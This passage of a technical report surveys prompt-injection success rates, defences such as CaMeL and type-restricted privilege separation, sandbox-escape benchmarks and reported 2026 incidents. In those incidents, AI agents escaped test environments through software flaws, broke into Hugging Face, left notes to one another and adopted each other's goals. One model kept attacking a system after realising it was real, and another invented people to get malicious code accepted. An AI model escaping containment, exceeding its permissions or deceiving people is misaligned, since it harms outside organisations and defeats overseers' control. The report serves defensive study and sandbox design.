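Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, but no published result guarantees that they will always resist it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini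 2.5 Pro.

The competition gave attackers unusual advantages. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the competition. Strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

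If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate rose more slowly, so the model probably resisted some kinds of attack consistently and was much weaker against others. Even so, 63% is far too high for a security boundary.

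How often attacks succeed also depends on where the agent works. According to VentureBeat, in tests published in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

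Newer models do better on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded even without an added defence. They caution that this does not show general resistance, because an attacker who adapted to the model might do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks.

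Training makes a model misread fewer inputs, but the condition in the first section must hold for every input. Nobody knows how to check this for all possible text, so some researchers have tried to build agents that stay safe even when the model misreads something.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

One defense is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. Simon Willison, a programmer, described it in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". Google DeepMind published a fuller version, CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), in 2025.

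CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, including its calls to the tools and the quarantined model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Julie. In simplified form, the privileged model might write:

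`notes = find_file("meeting notes")`

`summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)`

`send_email("Julie", summary)`

The privileged model finishes writing this program before the interpreter opens the notes, and it never receives the contents of `notes` or `summary`. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the notes to send the company's passwords to a stranger, the quarantined model may treat it as a real instruction. But the quarantined model can only return a strange summary, because the program has no line that reads passwords or sends anything to a stranger.

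Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity: the agent can use its tools only in ways the program set in advance, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

An attacker may still be able to change the values that a fixed program uses. Suppose the user had instead asked the agent to email everyone who attended the meeting. The addresses would come from the notes, and an attacker who could edit the notes could add one. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and passes the labels on when the program combines values. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

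These labels stay attached to values in a program and record when text came from a stranger, so a later step can check the source. Pillar's proposed records would do the same for files in a project.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL had a 67% completion rate. They attribute many of the failures to strict policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky.

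Planning in advance can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with CaMeL's policies switched off. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because CaMeL had fixed its program before reading any of the data. In some tasks, for example, the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent could have added the step, but CaMeL had to follow its original program.

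Policies can reduce usefulness further. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning them on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

The overhead is even greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so its program needs a branch for each thing that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

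Foerster and colleagues report that their protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. The protected agent completed 62 of them when it had five attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. With one attempt at each, it completed 31. The defence also used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for text.

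CaMeL's drawbacks will probably keep shrinking as models improve, because it depends heavily on how well the privileged model can plan. A company whose agent handles payments may already find it acceptable for the agent to complete fewer tasks. A developer who wants an agent to explore an unfamiliar program would have more reason to object.

### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

The interpreter's labels are useful only if they are correct. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's tracking can miss some indirect ways one value influences another, and pointed out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound.

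Their alternative is a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every step of a program passes the label on. A programmer must explicitly mark any decision to trust an untrusted value, which makes these decisions easier to review. Their computer-checked proof shows that untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the outcomes that the labels protect, except by affecting whether the program finishes or where the programmer has chosen to trust an untrusted value. On the banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL run without its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

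Untrusted data can also influence which of a program's existing branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". It cannot add a new action to the program, but an action that suits one situation may be harmful in another. They tested two defences, including comparing several sources of information about the screen, and neither was reliable. CaMeL's policies help little here, because a policy can restrict an action like "send an email", but a click has no fixed meaning.

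CaMeL has another weakness when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected agents that each used CaMeL. One agent's program inserted text from a database into a request to another agent, which read the whole request as its user's instructions. The second agent's privileged model therefore received text that the first agent had correctly labelled as untrusted, including a hidden order. The researchers named this "boundary laundering" and proved that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately cannot rule it out if any tool returns untrusted data.

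Their repair splits each request into a message that the receiving agent's privileged model can read and a set of values that it cannot. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repair. The repair lowered success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

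Tallam and Miller raise more practical objections. CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so it offers no protection if an attacker persuades the user to paste a malicious request. It needs two models, which adds delay and expense. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. They propose strict checks for irreversible actions and lighter ones for harmless actions. This seems sensible, but they have not tested it on CaMeL.

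### Letting only narrow types through

Some tasks are impossible if the model that chooses the actions knows nothing about the untrusted text. For example, an agent that fixes bugs needs to know what the bug is, and the only description may be in a report that a stranger wrote. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to give the model some of this information without showing it the text.

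Their design also has a privileged and a quarantined agent. The quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and fills in a form, which the privileged agent then reads. The form can contain only four types of data:

- whole numbers
- numbers with a fractional part
- true or false
- a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance

The form can have many fields and lists of values, but the developer limits the length of each list because a long enough one could spell out a message. The quarantined agent can also store free text for the user, but the privileged agent cannot read that text.

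In the paint shop, a clerk would read each customer's letter and fill in a card with a number of tins and a colour from the shop's list. The machine's operator would see only the card. A letter containing "ignore the owner and unlock the till" might confuse the clerk, but the card has no space for that instruction.

The receiver controls which types it accepts, as with the data-only formats in the previous section. Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test the idea.

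The shopping agent has to judge products partly by their reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Two such scores have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, so each review can convey less than 7 bits of information. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

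The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent turns each reply into a list of time slots, and the privileged agent compares the slots with the user's calendar.

The bug-fixing agent needs a more complicated form. The quarantined agent chooses a category of bug from a list, estimates the size of the repair, and identifies suspicious parts of the code by file number and line numbers. Another agent uses this form to write three plans. A quarantined judge, which can read the original report, then picks the best plan but returns only its number. The privileged agent receives the form and the chosen plan, and makes the repair.

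| Agent | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence | Attacks successful without defence | Attacks successful with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents were as useful as before, because scores and time slots contained nearly everything they needed. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Bug reports often explain in ordinary language what the program should have done, and a category and some line numbers convey little of that.

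The tests used simple, fixed attack messages, so the rates without a defence are weak evidence of how the agents would fare against a skilled attacker. The zeros are more informative because the design prevents the privileged agent from ever reading the attack text, however clever it is.

The developer has to design a suitable form for each kind of task, which took a lot of experimentation for the bug-fixing agent. The method therefore suits an agent with one well-defined job better than a general assistant.

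An attacker can also supply false data that fits the permitted types. A false bug report could send the agent to the wrong part of the code, and fake reviews could raise a bad product's score. Jacob and colleagues consider this a different problem from prompt injection, since the agent is still doing the task its user gave it. Using the median score limits the influence of any single review but would not help if one person had written most of them.

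## How capable agents have got out of test environments, and how often misread data was the cause

People found most of the flaws described so far, but a capable agent might escape a sandbox in quite different ways. Some direct evidence has appeared since early 2026, from a benchmark that measures how well models escape from containers and from several incidents in which models under test broke into real organisations' systems. Misread data was not the stated means of escape in any of these incidents, but it played a part in the later stages of the most serious one.

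### A sandbox inside a sandbox

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March. The benchmark comes from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Each task runs in a container inside a virtual machine. The researchers put a file with a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container, and a model passes only if it submits the exact string. A model that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine.

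Each of the 18 tasks contains a planted weakness of a publicly known type. Four tasks concern orchestration (software such as Kubernetes that manages many containers), eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the host's kernel. Some of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs, and others are old flaws in runc or Linux. The model is told to escape but not which weakness is present.

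Nine models tried each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks had five levels of difficulty. The largest models usually passed those at the two easiest levels, which would take a security professional less than half an hour. At the third level, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model passed a task at the two hardest levels.

Overall, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts, Opus 4.5 in 49% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27%, partly because it gave up in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 always continued until its tokens ran out. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

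These results were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, passed every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had crashed it during an attack. The comparison with the earlier models is not quite fair, because the researchers gave the newer ones 100 million tokens per attempt, and success rates rise with the number of tokens. But a company defending a sandbox can't assume that an attacker will use few tokens.

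Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as the chance of a break-in at a well-defended company. They planted the weaknesses themselves, nobody was monitoring the model, and the tasks cover only some of the ways people set up containers. The benchmark also leaves out hypervisor escapes and flaws in applications, such as unsafe deserialization, so its results reveal little about several of the cases in this report. It shows that models can exploit known weaknesses, but not how often real sandboxes have them or whether models can find new ones.

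### OpenAI's agents and the package proxy

An incident at OpenAI in July gave evidence about new flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release, both running with reduced safeguards. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and searched for the answers.

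The test environment had no direct internet access. Agents could install software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from public sites and kept copies, so it had internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, this was a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets someone make a server send requests on their behalf. Artifactory was therefore a confused deputy, much like Chrome's broker.

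The agents had already reached the internet in late May through Artifactory, and in June they used another flaw to become its administrators. OpenAI found the June break-in after an outage on 4 July. It then blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt Artifactory. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July.

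The agents also broke out of containers on OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, but OpenAI doesn't describe the flaw. On 19 July, others got out of a container through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public, the kind of escape SandboxEscapeBench tests.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's account. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that the models found unknown flaws in Artifactory and that JFrog has fixed them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the behaviour of about 1,200 agents over a week that OpenAI chose. Their investigation is therefore more useful for understanding what the agents were trying to do than for checking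 which flaws let them out.

### Where misread data did play a part

One Artifactory flaw from this incident closely matches the mismatches described in earlier sections. Artifactory interpreted the same request one way when deciding where to store a container image and another way when deciding where to fetch it from. The agents could therefore store their own image under the name of a trusted one. The paint shop would have the same problem if it read a delivery form one way to order the paint and another way to choose a shelf, so that red tins ended up on the shelf marked blue.

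The agents tried to get a test machine to run their image. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did, and says the attempt did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* lists the fixed versions as 7.146.35 and 7.161.16.

Another flaw was in deserialization. Artifactory rebuilt objects from package data before checking that this was safe, which let the agents run code on its server. They used this flaw on 13 July, after they had already been on the internet for days.

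Agents also treated one another's messages as instructions. They were supposed to work separately, but they left notes for each other in Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from other agents rather than a human attacker. The messages affected what the agents did, but they did not open the route to the internet.

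### Test environments that were already online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package site removed it.

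These models could reach the internet without escaping from their test environments. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies, and they mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

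Nothing was checking the connections, so even a model that understood its situation perfectly could have reached the same systems. The models took real systems for simulated ones, which could be called a misreading, but there was no check that approved one thing and let another through. Opus 4.7 did realise in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued. Only the newest of the three models, a research version, stopped when it realised this.

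Two other companies had the same problem with Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. It attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration and said the model had not needed a sophisticated escape or an unknown flaw. Meta's Muse Spark also broke into a company's systems. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and involved no sandbox escape, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

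AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

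AISI says that no agent escaped from its sandbox. The agents had permission to use the internet but no specific instructions about what they could do there, and nobody was monitoring them in real time.

### The incidents sorted by cause

The table also includes an escape in April, when Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try to get out of a sandbox and it did. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model developed what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit.

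| Disclosed in 2026 | Models | How they reached the internet | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | An exploit, after instructions to escape | Not disclosed |
| July | OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | An unknown flaw in Artifactory | Another software flaw |
| July | Three Claude models | Irregular's environment was online by mistake | Misconfiguration |
| August | An OpenAI model | Irregular's environment was online by mistake | Misconfiguration |
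| August | Muse Spark | Irregular's environment was online by mistake | Misconfiguration |
| August | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI allowed it | Excess permission |

None of the six is known to have started with representation confusion. The request forgery in Artifactory is the hardest to classify. NCSC-NL (2026), the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, attributes one of Artifactory's request-forgery flaws to poor validation of web addresses. The part that checked an address might have read it differently from the part that used it, as in Claude Code's network filter, or the check might have been too lenient. The public description fits either explanation.

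The three misconfigurations should not count as three independent pieces of evidence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the later disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, so one company's mistake accounts for half of the table.

### Whether configuration matters more than subtle flaws

Some of this evidence suggests that developers should worry mainly about configuration and excess permissions. Most of the models in the table reached the internet because somebody had left access open. In SandboxEscapeBench, configuration mistakes were generally the easiest weaknesses to exploit. The benchmark itself contained an accidental one. Its virtual machine still had default login details, and models used them to get the secret string without exploiting the planted weakness. The flaws Pillar found in coding tools also mostly depended on what agents had permission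 to write or contact.

Configuration also contributed to OpenAI's incident. Many test runs shared one Artifactory password, which the agents could use to leave each other messages without exploiting a flaw. Artifactory could send requests to the wider internet, so exploiting a flaw in it was enough to give the agents internet access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. The agents then got into Hugging Face, partly by using passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet.

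The opposing argument is that subtle flaws will be the main way out once developers have fixed these mistakes. A count of past incidents is weak evidence against this, because a model that already has internet access has no reason to search for a flaw. Irregular's environment shows how models behave when they already have a way out. OpenAI's environment was closed, at least by the standards of the time, but the agents in it still found a way out, and they found another after OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about.

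Models are also getting better at finding such flaws. JFrog says they are becoming "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. After the incident, OpenAI's models found more flaws in Artifactory during the company's review. AI has helped Google find many more bugs in Chrome. Anthropic reported the Firecracker flaw that AWS fixed in April, though that does not prove that a model found it.

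Finding an unknown flaw is still much more expensive than exploiting a known one. According to JFrog, the chain of events at OpenAI took 3 million GPU hours, compared with about a dollar for an attempt at SandboxEscapeBench. That total covers everything the agents did, including the attack on Hugging Face, so the escape alone must have taken less. The cost will probably also fall, because models quickly went from failing the benchmark's hardest tasks to passing them.

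The two positions are compatible, and Irregular nearly holds both. It believes that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents of this kind today, but may not as models become stronger. A developer with limited time should start with configuration, because mistakes there are easy to exploit and usually easy to fix. But OpenAI's case suggests that good configuration is already not enough to contain the most capable models, since every useful sandbox has to let the agent contact something.

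Even then, misread data would be only one of several kinds of subtle flaw. NCSC-NL's summary of the Artifactory flaws, which it links to OpenAI's models, describes 12 problems, of which six are failures to check permissions or credentials properly and four are request forgeries. Only the other two, the deserialization flaw and a file path that could lead outside its intended folder, clearly belong to the families covered here. Adding the request that Artifactory read in two ways, which has its own advisory, brings the count to three out of 13, or seven if all the request forgeries also turned out to involve mismatched readings. This is a small sample from one product, and other software that agents depend on may have a different mix.

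## What the repairs have in common, and how they apply to an agent's sandbox

The table compares the eight cases from the earlier sections. Where a program had several flaws, it shows one of them.

| Case | What crossed | How the checking side read it | How the acting side read it | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | An array from a web page's script | An array whose type had not changed | Data of the wrong type, such as a number read as a memory address | Offsets and table entries replaced raw pointers, so damage should stay inside the sandbox |
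| Chrome's broker | The number -2 | A handle the renderer already held | The broker's own thread | The broker rejects every number from -12 to -1 |
| Xen | A request in shared memory | The value at the first reading | The value at a later reading | The backend copies the request, then checks and uses the copy |
| runc | A file path | The file runc expected | Whatever file a link led to | runc opens the file once, checks it and keeps using it |
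| vm2 | The "cause" attached to an error | Part of an error report | A live host object | vm2 cleans causes too, though later flaws got around this |
| Claude Code | A host name | The whole name | A shortened name | Names that the two sides would read differently no longer get through |
| LangChain | A record with a reserved key | Ordinary data | An object to build | LangChain marks such records as data and builds only listed classes |
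| Agents that read web pages | Text from a stranger | Information for the task | An order to follow | No complete repair; some designs keep the text away from the model that chooses actions |

### Where the cases differ

In V8 and LangChain, the fault was about type. In Xen it was about timing, since the backend would have been right if the memory had not changed. In runc and Claude Code it was about naming, because a path or host name led somewhere the check had not approved. In the other three cases it was about authority, because a renderer, a script or a web page was able to use the host's powers. These groups overlap, since -2 is also a name and a file path can lead to different files at different times.

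A repair for one type of fault may do nothing for another. Copying the request into private memory fixed Xen's problem, but it would not have helped Chrome, because the copied value would still have been -2.

Memory-safe languages would have prevented few of these flaws. runc is written in Go, LangChain in Python, and vm2 in JavaScript, languages that normally prevent invalid memory accesses. Claude Code's filter failed where JavaScript text was passed to an interface that followed C's rules. Chrome's broker is written in C++, but it made a valid request to Windows. Prompt injection does not involve memory errors.

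The remaining cases are V8 and Xen. A memory-safe language would not protect the machine code that V8's compiler generates. In Rust, Xen's developers would have had to mark their access to shared memory as unsafe. That might have led them to check it more carefully, but Firecracker's developers made a similar mistake in Rust.

### Checking the whole input first

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research programme that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, set out its principles in December 2011. A program should check the whole input against a grammar before acting on any part of it. Formats should be as simple as their purpose allows, and programs that exchange data should have equivalent parsers.

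Many programs instead scatter their checks among the code that acts on the input, a practice LangSec researchers call "shotgun parsing". In the paint shop, the machine might start mixing after reading the first line of an order and not detect that the order is invalid until it reads the last line.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues examined 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. Most of the other 12 involved cryptography or concurrency (operations that overlap in time). These judgements come from advocates of better input handling, but it is still striking that so many flaws in an encryption library had little to do with encryption.

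### Why simple formats are easier to compare

The argument for simple formats depends on what kind of machine can recognise them. A finite-state machine reads one character at a time and has a fixed number of states, so it can store only a limited amount of information. Formats that such a machine can recognise are called regular. One example is a string of letters, digits, hyphens and dots.

JSON is not regular, because lists can nest to any depth and a parser has to remember how many brackets are open. The parser therefore needs a stack, a form of memory that can grow without limit. A format is context-free if a finite-state machine with a stack can recognise it.

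Whether two finite-state machines accept the same inputs can be settled by running them side by side. If one has 10 states and the other has 12, together they can be in at most

10 × 12 = 120

combined states. A program can explore every combination that the machines can reach. If it finds one where only one machine would accept, the path to that combination spells out an input on which they disagree. If it finds none, the machines agree on every input, however long.

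With a stack, the number of combinations is unlimited, so this search may never finish. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of context-free grammars. A program that tries every input in order of length will eventually find a difference if there is one, but if the grammars are equivalent, it will search forever.

Deterministic context-free formats are an important exception. A machine with a stack can read them without guessing which step to take next. Géraud Sénizergues proved that a procedure can decide whether two such formats are the same, and Momot and colleagues recommend that designers use nothing more complex.

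However, the condition in the first section requires containment rather than equivalence. The set of inputs that are safe on the acting side must contain the set that the checking side approves. The side-by-side search can check this too for regular formats. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) points out that no general procedure can check it for deterministic context-free formats.

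Some unambiguous context-free grammars are not deterministic, although their report claims that all of them are. So a designer cannot assume that a format belongs to the easier deterministic class just because each text has only one reading.

### What this means for a pair of parsers

The impossibility result rules out a single procedure that works for every pair of grammars, but developers can still prove that a particular parser is correct, as EverParse does for the parsers it generates. They can also avoid the question by using the same parser on both sides. Android's developers eventually did this after the "Master Key" flaws. The program that verified an app's signature had read the package differently from the program that installed the app, so an attacker could get Android to verify one set of contents and install another.

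The result also concerns only which inputs the parsers accept, not what they extract. Both programs in the paint shop accept the order with two colours, but one reads blue and the other red. Möller and colleagues found thousands of valid JSON texts that popular parsers read differently, although Sassaman and colleagues described JSON as close to their ideal for exchanging complex data. A context-free grammar cannot even require all the names in a JSON object to be different if the names can be of any length.

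In *Certified Splitting*, Nidhögg (2026) compares how tokenizers split an input as well as whether they accept it. Tokenizers are simple parsers that split text into pieces called tokens, and the ones in this work always take the longest token that fits. Suppose one tokenizer has the tokens a, b and ab, and another has only a and b. Both accept every string of a's and b's, but the first reads "ab" as one token and the second as two. Nidhögg proved that a program can decide whether two such tokenizers ever split an input differently, provided that regular languages define their tokens. If the tokenizers can differ, the program produces an example. The comparison covers only where tokens begin and end, so two tokenizers could pass and still give the same piece of text different meanings.

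Applying such results to real software is harder. They compare grammars or simple machines, but most parsers are ordinary programs. No general procedure can determine how an arbitrary program behaves. Even a regular format can be too large to search. The 2011 report classes formats with length fields, which give the length of another part, as more complex than context-free. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016) points out that a length field of limited size is regular, because it has finitely many values. But a 32-bit field has about 4.3 billion values, and a finite-state machine that counts down from the largest needs at least that many states.

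LangSec also helps little when the two sides parse the input identically. Chrome and Windows read -2 as the same number, and runc and the kernel could parse every character of a path the same way. Xen's backend could have had a perfect parser and still used a value that changed after the check.

### Six design rules

The repairs suggest six rules for anyone designing a sandbox boundary:

1. Parse the input once and pass on the parsed value. The acting side then has no original text to read differently. The 2011 report gives intrusion detectors as an example of the opposite approach. They watch a program's traffic and try to predict how the program will read it, so they have to imitate its parser exactly.
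2. Copy the data before checking it, and use only the copy. If the data names something that can change, such as a file, open the file and check what has opened.
3. Send plain data instead of live objects. Poll (2018), in *LangSec revisited*, argues that even ordinary strings are too vague, since the same type can hold a file path, a web address or a database command. Poll recommends separate types for different languages and for trusted and untrusted data. A function that requires an approved web address could then refuse any other text.
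4. Keep real references on the trusted side. The sandbox can hold a number that selects an entry in the host's table, as in V8, or a limited credential that a proxy replaces with the real one.
5. Refuse unknown values. vm2 handed over host objects it did not recognise, and Claude Code's filter treated an empty list as permission to connect anywhere.
6. Test the boundary as if an attacker already controlled everything inside it. V8's developers do this with a special build that lets tests corrupt the sandbox's memory.

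The rule about unknown values conflicts with Postel's law, an old principle of internet engineering that advises programmers to be liberal in what they accept from others. Sassaman and colleagues argue that this helps programs work together but makes parsing less consistent. Consistency should generally take priority in an agent's sandbox, because a refused request is only an inconvenience and the model can try again.

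Refusing unknown values also means listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and tested the bypasses in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

### Fetching a page and saving a summary

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a page about bicycle repair at a particular web address and save a summary. A harness that follows the six rules could use two models, as CaMeL does. One plans the task from the user's message, and the other reads the page and has no tools. The limits below are examples.

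| Boundary | Type allowed |
|---|---|
| Planning model to harness | A request with one field, a web address |
| Harness to proxy | A parsed address: `https`, a host name on the user's allowlist, and a path |
| Proxy to harness | At most 2 megabytes of text, or an error code from a fixed list |
| Harness to summarising model | The page, as free text |
| Summarising model to harness | A summary of at most 3,000 characters |
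| Harness to file system | Plain text for one new file, in a folder the harness has already opened |
| Harness to planning model | "Saved", "refused" or "failed" |

The harness parses the URL once and gives the proxy the separate parts. The proxy looks up the host name, checks the resulting IP address and connects to that same address. If the website redirects the request, the proxy checks the new URL from the beginning, as it would for a new request.

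The harness keeps the page and the summary in its own table and gives the planning model only the labels "page 1" and "summary 1". It also chooses the file name, so neither model can supply a path. The file system receives the text and a reference to an open folder, and the harness does not overwrite existing files.

As with CaMeL, an instruction hidden in the page could at most make the summarising model return a false or useless summary. The types in the table cannot prevent that.

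Another program might later treat the saved file as instructions, so the harness should also record that the text came from the web and save it in a folder whose files the user's editor does not run.

The harness's own parsers need care too. Von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, report that developers usually parse a model's structured output alongside the rest of the application, without isolating the parser. They also warn that many tools for producing structured output do not guarantee the requested format. The harness should therefore check every field, even when it has requested a particular format.

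### WebAssembly's component interface

Developers can use an existing boundary of this kind, WebAssembly's Component Model. Ordinary WebAssembly modules mostly exchange numbers, so one module might pass text to another by giving the text's position and length in memory. Both modules would have to agree on how to encode the text, and one would need access to the other's memory.

A component is a WebAssembly program with a declared interface. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Component Model Concepts*, developers write the interface in a language called WIT, which lists functions and the types they accept and return. The Bytecode Alliance is an organisation that develops WebAssembly software. For the summary task, part of an interface might look like this:

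`fetch-page: func(page: borrow<approved-page>) -> result<string, fetch-error>;`

`save-summary: func(text: string) -> result<u32, save-error>;`

The first function accepts a temporary reference to a page that the host has approved, and returns either text or an error. The second accepts text and returns either the number of characters saved or an error. A "world" lists everything a component offers and needs. If the host supplied only these two functions, the component would have no function for opening other files or contacting other servers.

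The design follows several of the six rules. Bytecode Alliance's *Why the Component Model?* explains that a component cannot share its memory with others. The component interacts with the outside only through the functions in its interface. All components use the same binary encoding for values, which Bytecode Alliance's *Canonical ABI* describes as an agreement on such things as how to represent whole numbers and text. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly outside browsers, lists the types that can cross the interface, including numbers, text, lists, optional values and references to resources. It copies a function's arguments into the component's memory before calling the function.

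However, a `string` can still hold any text. If the host passed the summary to a shell, the Component Model would not stop the shell from interpreting it as a command.

The implementation has also had flaws. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. The developers had found 11 of them in a three-week search with AI models. Three were in the code that passes text between components:

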